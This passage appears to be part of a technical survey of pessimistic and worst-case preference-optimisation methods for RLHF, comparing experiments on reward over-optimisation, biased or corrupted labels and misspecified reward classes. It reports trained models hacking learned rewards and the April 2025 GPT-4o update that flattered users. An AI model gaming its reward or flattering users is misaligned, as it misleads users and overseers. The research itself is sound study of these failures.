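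No such inequality holds for the KL divergence. In the earlier example, a response's probability rises from one in a million to one half at a KL divergence of only 6.2. If the fitted reward is 10 too high for that response and correct for all others, the average squared error over compared pairs is only 0.0002, but the fitted reward overestimates the policy's expected reward by 5. The KL penalty offsets this overestimate only if $\beta$ is above 0.8, and at that strength a real reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by only 3.5. For the same policy, $D(\pi)$ is 250,000, so the χ² penalty offsets the overestimate with any $\tau$ above 0.00004.

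χPO combines both penalties, and the change to DPO is tiny. The reward implied by a policy becomes $\beta(\rho+\log\rho)$ plus a constant, in place of $\beta\log\rho$, and the new expression goes into the same loss. A response's probability now grows roughly in proportion to its reward, where before it grew exponentially. With $\beta=0.1$, take one response that keeps its starting probability and another whose reward is higher by 1. Under the KL penalty the second becomes 22,000 times as likely as before, and under χPO 8.8 times.

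Huang and colleagues prove that the loss against a competitor is of order $\sqrt{D(\pi)/n}$, with a factor exponential in the reward range. They assume that the class of policies contains the best regularised policy and that the rewards implied by policies in the class are bounded. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, which excludes policies that make a very rare response common.

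It does not help with moderately rare responses. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, any policy that never answers $b$ and sometimes answers $a$ minimises the χPO loss, as it does the DPO loss, so an even split between $a$ and $c$ remains optimal. The reference policy already answers $c$ 10% of the time, so the even split makes $c$ only five times as likely, which is a modest increase. Only RPO's supervised term removes $c$.

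Measuring coverage by probabilities also doesn't account for the reward model's ability to generalise from similar responses. T would count as uncovered because no labeller compared it, even though the data had tested its features. The problem is worse for long responses. If training makes each token of a 500-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes about $5\times10^{20}$ times as likely, though its style may change only slightly.

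The table sets out what each approximation keeps, assuming in every case that the true reward fits the model.

| Method | Form of the set | Inner solution | What survives of the guarantee | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbPO | charge for poor fit | gradient steps on a linear layer | $\sqrt K$ regret, if each round is solved exactly and $w$ is well chosen | enhancer policy, alternating updates |
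| RPO | charge for poor fit, plus KL | closed form inside the DPO loss | $1/\sqrt n$ bound for convex reward classes | one supervised term |
| AdvPO | ellipsoid over last-layer weights | formula for the whole policy | coverage bound, if $M$ uses feature differences and $b$ is large enough | one matrix |
| InfoRM distance penalty | ellipsoid built from the starting model's responses | formula for each response | more cautious bound, if the comparisons came from the starting model | one small matrix |
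| Ensemble | a few trained reward models | lowest score, or mean minus variance | none | several reward models |
| χPO | none | closed form inside the loss | $\sqrt{D(\pi)/n}$ bound | none beyond DPO |

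## Do these methods beat standard preference optimisation in experiments?

In Jia's experiments, PbPO beats the best standard preference optimisation method by 4 to 7 points in average accuracy on five benchmarks. It is much less certain that the worst-case objective causes the improvement.

To show whether these methods beat standard preference optimisation, an experiment must compare training with and without the worst-case term and change nothing else. To test for over-optimisation, it must also track the true reward, or a good stand-in, as the learned reward rises. Because PbPO is an online method, the experiment should also collect new comparisons during training. One study of repeated RLHF comes close to meeting all three conditions, but it takes the worst case over a handful of past reward models rather than a confidence set.

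### PbPO's results

Jia trained two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Each of 300 rounds produced 32 pairs of responses, and GPT-4 chose the better one in each pair. Jia measured accuracy on five benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The benchmarks were BBH (hard reasoning tasks), AGIEval, ARC-C and MMLU (mostly knowledge questions), and GSM8K (mathematical word problems).

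DPO and PPO, two of the standard methods, used a fixed set of comparisons between responses from other LLaMA2 and Qwen2 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Online DPO and online PPO collected new pairs of responses for 300 rounds. Best-of-10 distillation trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring of ten sampled responses.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 48.4 | 63.6 |
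| DPO | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| PPO | 49.2 | 67.2 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| Best-of-10 distillation | 49.6 | 67.5 |
| PbPO, one score per response, 100 rounds | 52.7 | 69.0 |
| 200 rounds | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| 300 rounds | 57.1 | 71.8 |
| PbPO, one score per token, 100 rounds | 52.7 | 69.2 |
| 200 rounds | 55.7 | 71.0 |
| 300 rounds | 57.6 | 72.4 |

PbPO scores higher after 100 rounds than any online baseline does after 300. The reported spreads on individual benchmarks are between 0.2 and 0.7 points, so random seeds do not explain the gap. On BBH with Qwen2-7B, best-of-10 distillation scores 68.2 and PbPO at most 68.0, the one small exception to Jia's claim that PbPO surpasses the baselines on all five datasets.

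Token-level rewards do slightly better than response-level rewards, mainly on GSM8K, where they lead by about 2 points. Token-level rewards have the larger regret bound, but neither bound is informative at this scale, so the experiment neither supports nor contradicts the theory.

The experimental design makes the margin hard to interpret. Jia describes online DPO as similar to a self-rewarding method, in which a model judges its own responses, but does not state whether GPT-4 labelled this baseline's pairs. If GPT-4 did not, PbPO had better labels. PbPO also trains a second policy, the enhancer, in every round, and the paper does not compare the methods at equal computation.

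Most of the benchmark questions have one correct answer, which GPT-4 can often give, so a preference label on two answers to a word problem can work much like an answer key. Jia takes the prompts from "the training set" but doesn't say which one, so it is unclear how closely they resemble the test questions.

Accuracy has the advantage of not depending on the reward model or GPT-4's judgements, but it barely detects the usual symptoms of over-optimisation, because a model that has learned to pad its answers or hedge can still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. The paper also doesn't plot a gold reward against the learned reward, so it doesn't measure over-optimisation directly.

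PbPO's average accuracy keeps rising through 300 rounds, but on LLaMA2-7B with response-level rewards the gains shrink from 4.3 points in the first 100 rounds to 3.0 in the second and 1.4 in the third. The results table gives only final figures for the baselines, so readers can't tell whether a baseline over-optimised, peaking early and then declining, or never improved much.

### What the ablations remove

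Jia reports two ablations on LLaMA2-7B, each removing one part of the algorithm to see how much it contributes. The results are given as curves, without a table of numbers. Final accuracy is lower when the enhancer is removed and both responses in each pair are sampled from the baseline policy. Jia describes the algorithm as performing "significantly worse" when it drops the min-max step and trains greedily on a reward model fitted in each round.

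This is the paper's best evidence for the worst-case step, and it goes beyond what the theory predicts. When an enhancer collects the data, a greedy main policy has the same regret guarantee as a worst-case one, so the theory gives no reason to expect a large difference.

However, the ablation changes how often the reward model is updated as well as the degree of caution. Full PbPO keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes, while the ablated version fits it once per round and then holds it fixed. Part of the difference could come from the reward model tracking the policy more closely in full PbPO. A cleaner control would keep the alternating updates and remove only the term that makes the reward model unfavourable to the policy.

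Jia tests the likelihood weight $w$ at 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1, but this test does not supply that control. With $w=0$, the labels have no influence and the reward model fails to learn effectively, so this setting only tests whether the data term is necessary. Removing the worst case would require a weight so large that the reward model simply fits the labels.

Among the positive weights, the two largest gave the best results. For the same data and the same change in the policy, raising $w$ from 0.01 to 0.1 shrinks the effective radius a hundredfold. The least pessimistic settings tested therefore did best, and weights of 1 or 10 might have done as well or better. Slow learning by the reward model could also explain the result, because a small $w$ scales down the gradient from the labels.

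The same approximation suggests that PbPO becomes nearly greedy over successive rounds, because the log-likelihood sums over all comparisons while $w$ stays fixed. If every pair is evenly matched and the policy moves one unit in exactly the direction those pairs test, the effective radius at $w=0.1$ falls from 6.3 after the first round to 0.6 after the tenth and 0.02 after the last. This radius is also proportional to the square of the distance moved, and a policy probably doesn't move far from its baseline in one round. If PbPO's advantage came from pessimism, most of it should appear early.

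Jia also varied the size of the reward model from 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models converged faster, but to lower performance. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models can withstand more optimisation, but the same pattern would probably appear without a worst-case step. Jia states that online PbPO outperforms an offline variant, but the results table doesn't include one. The closest evidence is that performance improves with more rounds.

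### Refitting the reward model without pessimism

Collecting new comparisons may reduce over-optimisation even without optimising against a worst-case reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small policy, with 410 million parameters, using learned reward models with 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward, labelling the pairs and scoring the results on 2,000 unseen prompts.

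Each of the four rounds consisted of collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts, training a new reward model and running 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. Best-of-60,000 sampling, by comparison, reaches a divergence of about 10. This is very heavy optimisation against a weak reward model, so over-optimisation should be easy to see.

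The study compares several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. In the simplest, each reward model is trained only on the latest comparisons and the policy restarts from the supervised model. This method is the most useful for isolating the effect of fresh data, because the reward models of the first and fourth rounds have the same size and the same amount of data, and differ only in which policy wrote the responses.

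In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative at KL divergences above about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, so refitting on the current policy's responses helps by itself. Wolf and colleagues ran this configuration with four random seeds and nearly all the others with eight.

Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds helped more, giving the highest gold score, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, this reward model had four times as much data as one trained on a single round, which accounts for at least part of its advantage. Drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons collected over four rounds against 4,000 collected at the start, so for pooled data the study doesn't show how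 much of the gain came from having more labels and how much from collecting them where they were more useful.

The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained under every design. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing gains for a policy that continues from where it stopped in the previous round. But the best results here came from restarting the policy each round.

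When each round continued from the previous policy, policies that had over-optimised in one round did not recover in the next, even with a better reward model, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. PbPO could have the same problem because its algorithm never returns the policy to the supervised model. However, its rounds are much shorter, with 32 comparisons each, so errors have less time to build up before new labels arrive.

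Repeated refitting is also not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if it still fits best on the comparisons produced by the policy trained against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that refitting converges to a stable model if small changes in the reward model change the policy's responses only slightly, but they note that PPO generally violates this condition. With a KL coefficient of 0.0001, for example, raising a response's reward by 0.001 multiplies its odds by about 22,000 under the optimal policy.

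Besides average scores, they compare the whole distribution of learned rewards with that of gold rewards, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The difference grew again at high KL divergence in every round, which suggests a problem that is not visible in the averages. However, a small difference would not establish that the two rewards agree, because the method does not match the scores response by response. If the gold scores were symmetric about their mean, a reward model that ranked every response in reverse could have an identical distribution.

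### The worst of several past reward models

Wolf and colleagues also trained policies using the lowest score that any reward model from the rounds so far gave each response. With reward models of 160 million parameters, this method did substantially better than with 70 million, and by the fourth round it came close to the result of training a single reward model on all the comparisons. Using the average score instead of the lowest also came close.

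In this experiment, both approaches used the same total set of labels over four rounds. One fitted a single reward model to all the labels, while the other fitted several models to parts of the data and took the minimum of their rewards. The single model did at least as well and needed only one evaluation per response.

This is not quite a test of a confidence set, because the set would have excluded some of these reward models. A model trained only on first-round comparisons may fit the later ones badly, and a likelihood set built from all the data would then drop it. Taking the minimum over all the models keeps it, so its low scores can still rule out responses that labellers have since judged.

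The minimum also depends on the absolute level of each reward model's scores, which comparisons cannot determine. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 1, and another scores them −3 and −2. The lowest scores are −3 and −2, so the ranking matches the second model's. Adding 10 to all of the second model's scores leaves its fit to every comparison unchanged, but the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and the ranking then matches the first model's. The paper's formula takes the minimum of the scores directly, so its result depends on these arbitrary levels unless the scores are centred first.

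A more informative experiment would train several reward models on all the comparisons, centre their scores, and compare the lowest score with the average at the same KL divergence.

### A distance penalty with and without

Miao and colleagues isolated the effect of a pessimistic term, but they used a fixed set of comparisons. They ran PPO on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using equal numbers of prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 judged each pair of final responses twice, with the order reversed the second time.

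The InfoRM reward model can be used alone, with the usual KL penalty, or with a penalty on a response's distance from the supervised model's responses. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so comparing them shows what the distance penalty adds. The figures below are its win rates, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Helpful prompts, against no penalty | Harmless prompts, against no penalty | Helpful prompts, against KL | Harmless prompts, against KL |
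|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52% | 61% | 72% | 53% |
| Llama3-8B | 53% | 63% | 73% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 61% | 67% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 58% | 67% | 52% |

The distance penalty clearly helps on harmless prompts, but its effect on helpful prompts is small. With 500 test prompts, for example, a win rate of 52% would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it would be hard to tell from an even result.

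The training curves help to explain the difference, because they show that pessimism helped most where some over-optimisation remained. Miao and colleagues had no gold reward, so they tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the supervised model's. With an ordinary reward model and no penalty, this win rate fell markedly late in training. InfoRM removed the decline on helpful prompts but only partly on harmless ones, and the distance penalty made those curves more stable too.

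The KL penalty did nearly as well as the distance penalty on harmless prompts but much worse on helpful prompts, probably because it constrained the policy where there was little over-optimisation to prevent. The size of the gap on helpful prompts may depend on the KL coefficient.

Another experiment used two helpful prompts for every harmless one, which lowers the risk of reward hacking. The distance penalty's win rate against plain InfoRM was 54% on harmless prompts and 51% on helpful ones. This smaller benefit is consistent with the penalty helping mainly when reward hacking is a risk.

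Miao and colleagues also count how many responses lie unusually far from the supervised model's responses, and treat a high count as a sign of reward hacking. Training with the distance penalty keeps this count low, but that is weak evidence that the penalty works, because a penalty on the same distance is almost guaranteed to have this effect. GPT-4 separately judged which responses were repetitive, off-target or overly cautious. These judgements are better evidence, and they also favour the penalty.

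InfoRM's own contribution does not come from pessimism. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, its accuracy is within about half a point of an ordinary reward model's in seven of eight cases. On other reward-model tests, it is more accurate every time, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. Accuracy on comparisons like those in training is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will better withstand optimisation.

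### Lowest score or average score?

The same experiments include ensembles, so we can compare using the worst case over several reward models with using their plain average. Miao and colleagues did not test the ensembles against each other, but they tested each one against InfoRM without a penalty. The next table gives each method's win rate against InfoRM, averaged over helpful and harmless test prompts.

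| Model | One reward model | One, with KL penalty | Ensemble average | Ensemble lowest | Average minus variance | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 25% | 35% | 31% | 35% | 32% | 26% |
| Llama3-8B | 29% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 35% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% | 35% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 40% | 39% | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Every ensemble does better than a single reward model without a penalty. Using the ensemble's lowest score works better than using its average on the two Llama models but worse on Mistral and Qwen, and the pattern is the same on the other two test sets. Much of the benefit of an ensemble seems to come from averaging out the members' separate errors. Win rates against a common opponent compare methods only indirectly, since a method can do well against one opponent and badly against another.

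A single reward model with a KL penalty does about as well as the best ensemble on three of the four models and uses much less compute. However, its average hides a large difference between harmless and helpful prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B, it wins 37.8% of comparisons against InfoRM and loses 29.7% on harmless prompts, but wins only 14.7% and loses 62.1% on helpful prompts.

Earlier work was more favourable to the conservative versions. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a gold reward and a single round of training. According to Wolf and colleagues, averaging the ensemble's members brought only limited improvement in that paper, and the promising results came from combining the ensemble with conservative optimisation. In their own experiments, they found no significant gain from averaging with their smaller reward models. The benefit of averaging therefore varies between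 settings, perhaps because the members' errors are more independent in some than in others.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect this if members trained on the same labels share some of their mistakes.

### Tests of optimism, and methods with a switch

Several online methods are optimistic about uncertain rewards, the opposite of worst-case training, so their good results are not necessarily evidence for it. Cen and colleagues tested VPO on summarisation, the ARC-Challenge science questions and two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. They report improved performance online and offline, but only the offline version is pessimistic.

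VPO is easy to ablate because setting $\alpha$, the strength of its extra term, to zero turns the offline version into DPO and the online version into online DPO. Comparing two runs that differ only in $\alpha$ would show the effect of pessimism or optimism without adding a second policy or changing how a reward model learns.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, add three corrections to this kind of loss, each with its own coefficient. One controls pessimism (or optimism online), one penalises long answers, and one limits the influence of labels that are very unlikely under the fitted reward. With all three off, the offline loss is plain DPO. They report that their method, DPO-COV, is effective both offline and online.

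Separate coefficients for the pessimism and length penalties are useful because the effects of the two penalties are easy to confuse in an experiment. If the reward model favours length, a pessimistic penalty may improve the policy just by keeping answers near their original length, and a simple length penalty might do as well. To attribute an improvement to pessimism, one has to change the pessimism coefficient and hold the length penalty fixed. Jia's accuracy benchmarks largely avoid this problem, but GPT-4's judgements of open-ended answers do not.

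Among the main methods from 2024, RPO and AdvPO are pessimistic but use a fixed set of comparisons. SELM and XPO collect data online but are optimistic, so their success would be evidence that deliberate exploration helps. PbPO is unusual in combining online data collection with a pessimistic main policy, so its own ablations are especially important.

| Study | Does it follow the true reward as the learned reward rises? | Does it collect comparisons online? | Does it isolate the worst-case term? |
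|---|---|---|---|
| PbPO (Jia) | No, it reports benchmark accuracy | Yes, 300 rounds | Partly: removing the term also changes how the reward model trains |
| Iterated RLHF (Wolf and colleagues) | Yes, with a gold reward model | Yes, 4 rounds | Only for the lowest score among past reward models |
| InfoRM with distance penalty (Miao and colleagues) | Partly: GPT-4 win rates during training | No | Yes, for a penalty on each response |
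| *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | Yes, with a gold reward model | No | Yes, for ensembles: conservative use against averaging |
| VPO (Cen and colleagues) | It reports task and chat benchmarks | Both versions | Setting $\alpha=0$ would do so offline; the online term is optimistic |

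## What if the true reward is not in the set?

The guarantees for worst-case training assume that the true reward is in the reward class (realisability) and that labels follow its Bradley-Terry probabilities. The likelihood-ratio argument that the true reward stays in the confidence set relies on the second assumption. If either assumption fails, more comparisons can shrink the set around a wrong reward.

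### A fixed preference for longer answers

Suppose a prompt has a concise answer and a long one, and the concise answer is better by 0.5. Every rater unknowingly adds 1 to the reward of the longer answer. The long answer then seems better by 0.5, and raters choose it 62% of the time, but they would choose it only 38% of the time under the true reward. The reward that includes the length bonus therefore fits the labels best, and each further comparison lowers the true reward's log-likelihood relative to that reward's by about 0.12 on average.

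The table uses the radius from the running estimate, which should keep the true reward in the set in all rounds with 95% probability.

| Comparisons | Wins for the long answer | True reward's loss of fit | Radius | Plausible reward of long minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | −1.53 to 2.93 |
| 40 | 25 | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.47 to 1.57 |
| 400 | 250 | 50 | 5.8 | 0.16 to 0.87 |

The true difference, −0.5, leaves the set after about 38 comparisons. With the concise answer as the baseline, the worst-case policy keeps giving that answer until about 170 comparisons, when the set no longer includes zero. It then switches to the long answer. After 400 comparisons, the policy appears to guarantee a gain of 0.16 but actually loses 0.5. Using the worst-case policy only delayed the mistake, which a greedy policy would have made as soon as the long answer took the lead.

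A smaller bias takes more comparisons to push the true reward out of the set, because the loss of fit grows roughly with the square of the bonus. If two answers are equally good and the bonus is 0.1, raters choose the longer one 52.5% of the time, and the true reward leaves the set after about 5,700 comparisons. Every answer has a length, though, so comparisons from all prompts can count toward that total.

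The theory still holds for the reward that the raters actually used. Call it $r^*+b$, where $b$ is the bonus, and write $V_{\text{lab}}$ for a policy's value under it and $b(\pi)$ for the policy's average bonus. Then

$$V_*(\pi)-V_*(\hat\pi)=\big[V_{\text{lab}}(\pi)-V_{\text{lab}}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[b(\hat\pi)-b(\pi)\big].$$

The guarantees limit the first bracket, and more data lower that limit. Nothing in the comparisons limits the second.

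### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

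This is a good example of a biased label but only a partial example of a failed confidence set. OpenAI doesn't describe using such a set, and thumbs rate single answers rather than compare two. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Still, the users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, so the new signal may have predicted immediate approval quite well. That suggests the problem was what the signal measured, more than a shortage of ratings. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Unlike collecting more of the same ratings, that would change what the feedback measures.

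Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training amplifies such a bias. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the reference policy's probability of agreeing with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the others. Under the KL-regularised policy, the probability of agreeing changes by

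$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If the reference policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and every agreeing response has a reward 0.5 higher, the trained policy agrees 29% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 97% with $\beta=0.1$. If the reference policy never agrees, there is no sycophancy for training to amplify. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can raise $m_1$ above $m_0$ even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

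Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that prevents this increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible in KL divergence. The penalty requires a way to detect agreement with false beliefs, so it helps only with a bias developers have already identified.

### Corrupted and biased labels

One reply to bad labels is the noise correction in DPO-COV, the method of Chen, Li and colleagues. It gives each label its own error. In comparison $i$, the first response wins with probability

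$$\sigma\big(r^*(x_i,y_1)-r^*(x_i,y_2)+\xi_i\big),$$

where $\xi_i$ is zero for a clean label. The method estimates the errors together with the reward and charges $\lambda|\xi_i|$ for each, so that most of them stay at zero.

The estimated error is zero unless the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability below $1-\lambda$, in which case it is just large enough to raise that probability to $1-\lambda$. This caps each label's pull on the fitted reward gap at $\lambda$, whereas in ordinary training the pull approaches 1 as the label becomes more surprising. With $\lambda=0.7$, as in the main experiments, the correction affects only labels to which the reward model gives less than a 30% chance.

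For $n$ comparisons and rewards between 0 and $R$, Chen and colleagues bound the policy's loss against the best policy by

$$(C^2+1)(3+e^R)\sqrt{\frac{\|\xi^*\|_1+5\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a coverage coefficient and $\|\xi^*\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the true errors. This loss counts a penalty for length and the KL penalty as well as the true reward. If the total error grows no faster than $\log n$, the bound shrinks at the same rate as for clean labels, apart from logarithms. The theorem still assumes that the true reward is in the class.

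The length bonus fits this noise model exactly, with an error of 1 in every comparison. But the total error is then $n$, and the bound never falls below $3+e^R$, which is more than the largest possible loss. A penalty that favours a few large errors can't remove a small error present in every label.

The theorem also gives no evidence that the correction helps. It requires $\lambda$ to be at least $\sigma(R)$. With $\lambda$ that large, the estimated errors are always zero, because no reward gap exceeds $R$ and so every reward model in the class gives any choice a probability of at least $1-\sigma(R)$. The theorem therefore bounds the damage that corrupted labels do to a pessimistic method with no correction.

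The experiments do test the correction. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against a GPT-4 model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark. For the last column, Chen and colleagues flipped a random quarter of the training labels.

| Method | Original labels | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.29% | 6.03% |
| Noise correction only | 7.04% | 6.80% |
| Pessimism only | 5.50% | 5.92% |
| Length penalty only | 7.30% | 6.38% |
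| DPO-COV, all three | 7.61% | 6.50% |

DPO-COV does best on the original labels, and the noise correction alone does best on the corrupted ones. The differences are small, and pessimism alone improves when a quarter of the labels are wrong. This suggests chance explains part of the pattern. The rows also use different strengths for the same correction, so comparing them doesn't isolate what each part adds.

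Random flips are a mild form of corruption. If one response wins 73% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels at random lowers its win rate to about 62%. The fitted reward gap shrinks, but the better response still ranks first. A bias shared by all raters can reverse the ranking, as the length bonus did.

Developers often check labels by looking at whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that this check may fail, because raters who work under the same conditions can develop the same bias. The paper focuses on biases that come from the rater's condition during labelling, unlike sycophancy, which concerns how the answer relates to the user's belief.

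DPO-COV fits the reward with any length bias left in and subtracts a fixed penalty per token only when it optimises the policy. In the example with the concise answer, a total penalty that was 1 larger for the long answer would restore the true reward exactly. But the right size of the penalty can't be inferred from the comparisons, because a real preference for detail and a bias towards length produce the same labels.

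### Preferences that no reward can express

Even when people label honestly, their labels may not fit any reward. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

No reward can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, but labellers' preferences can form this cycle. If each of these preferences holds two-thirds of the time and labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every answer the same reward, and the confidence set shrinks around that fit. If they compare mostly A with B and B with C, the best fit ranks A first and predicts that A beats C about 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

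Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, replace the reward with a preference function $P(y,y')$, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. Their confidence set contains the functions whose predictions on the compared pairs are close to those of the maximum-likelihood function $\hat P$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(P(y_i,y_i')-\hat P(y_i,y_i')\big)^2\le\log(\mathcal N/\delta),$$

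where $\mathcal N$ is now the number of candidate preference functions. Since the functions predict probabilities directly, there is no unidentified constant to remove. The guarantee also has no factor $\kappa$, because it concerns win rates and never converts them into rewards.

The objective becomes a game between two policies. Leaving out the KL penalties on both, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ \min_{P}\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y,y')\big].$$

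The minimum over $P$, like the earlier minimum over rewards, represents uncertainty and matters less as data accumulate, but the minimum over the opponent $\pi'$ remains even if the preferences are known exactly. In the example with three groups, always answering A wins only a third of the time against C. Choosing each answer with probability 1/3 wins half the time against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more.

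This generality requires better coverage. The data must be informative about how the best policy's responses compare with those of every possible opponent, whereas the reward-based method needs only a comparison with the baseline. Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide such coverage. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models of different sizes, which is far too high for one model's responses to cover the other's.

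They therefore also give an online algorithm without the pessimism. The main policy plays the game under the best-fitting preference function, and an enhancer explores, as in PbPO. In their experiments, a simpler enhancer samples four responses from the main policy and keeps the winner of a tournament, so it selects good responses rather than uncertain ones.

After three rounds, the online policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 17.7%, against 9.4% for training on fixed data with IPO, a relative of DPO. The gain could come entirely from collecting data online. The preference function's accuracy on a reward-model benchmark is better evidence in its favour. With the same base model and data, it predicted the better answer in 94.8% of reasoning comparisons, against 87.8% for a Bradley-Terry reward model, while their accuracy on chat was similar. But reasoning questions usually have a correct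 answer, so cycles should be rare, and the advantage probably comes from processing both answers together rather than from representing cycles.

The greedy bound that Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 also covers general preferences, but *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) still assumes both the Bradley-Terry model and realisability. Ye and colleagues assume that the true preference function is in their class. Their approach also does not help with biased labels, because a preference function fitted to the raters with the length bonus would favour the long answer too.

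### Features too poor for the true reward

Jia's reward model is a linear layer on a frozen network, so it can distinguish between responses only by the network's 4,096 features. If the true reward depends on something those features don't capture, no setting of the weights is right.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that training can make a policy worse even with unlimited, perfectly clean labels. In their example, three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, but the class contains only rewards of the form $(\alpha,-\alpha,0)$, which are linear in a single feature. If labellers mostly compare the first response with the last, the best fit is $\alpha\approx1$, which predicts those comparisons perfectly but ranks the best response last. With $\beta=1$ and a starting policy that gives each response equal probability, training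 lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.85.

If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is $\alpha\approx-0.43$, which ranks the best response first. So the choice of pairs determines the answer even without sampling error. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO finds the available reward whose predictions are closest to the truth on average over the compared pairs. A confidence set would shrink around the same reward.

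Online collection can help by changing which pairs the reward is fitted to. Once the policy in the example answers with the first response, PbPO's enhancer would choose the second, because its feature differs most from the first's. Labellers would prefer the second 73% of the time, and the fit would change sign. But this works only because the one available feature happens to separate the two responses. The enhancer can't select for differences that the features don't express.

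Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the DPO loss so that the fitted reward is no longer limited to what the policy can represent. It agreed better with held-out human preferences than DPO did. They note that the usual method, fitting a separate reward model, avoids the problem if that model is flexible enough. A linear layer on a frozen network may not be flexible enough.

Another option is to widen the confidence set. Suppose some reward model in the class is within $m$ of the true reward on every response. It can then be wrong about the reward gap between two responses by at most $2m$, which lowers its expected log-likelihood by at most $m^2/2$ per comparison. With $n$ comparisons, adding about $nm^2/2$ to the radius should therefore keep it in the set. The radius then grows in proportion to $n$, so the set stops shrinking. For evenly matched responses, the uncertainty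 about the gap never falls below about $2m$ in either direction.

The same allowance would work for the length bonus. Adding an eighth to the radius for each comparison keeps the true difference of −0.5 in the set, so the worst-case policy keeps giving the concise answer. But the interval still runs from about −0.5 to 1.6 no matter how many labels arrive, so the policy would also ignore a real advantage of the same size.

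Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove a regret bound with such an allowance for an optimistic method. They add $m$ to the uncertainty bonus, and their bound is of order

$$\frac1\beta\Big[D\log(NT/\delta)+T\,m^2\Big],$$

where $D$ again measures the complexity of the reward class and $N$ its size. The last term grows with every round, so the average loss need not go to zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\beta=0.1$ and $m=0.1$, it allows a loss of about 0.1 per round, ignoring constants. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) also adds an error term to its regret bound when the class only approximates the true reward.

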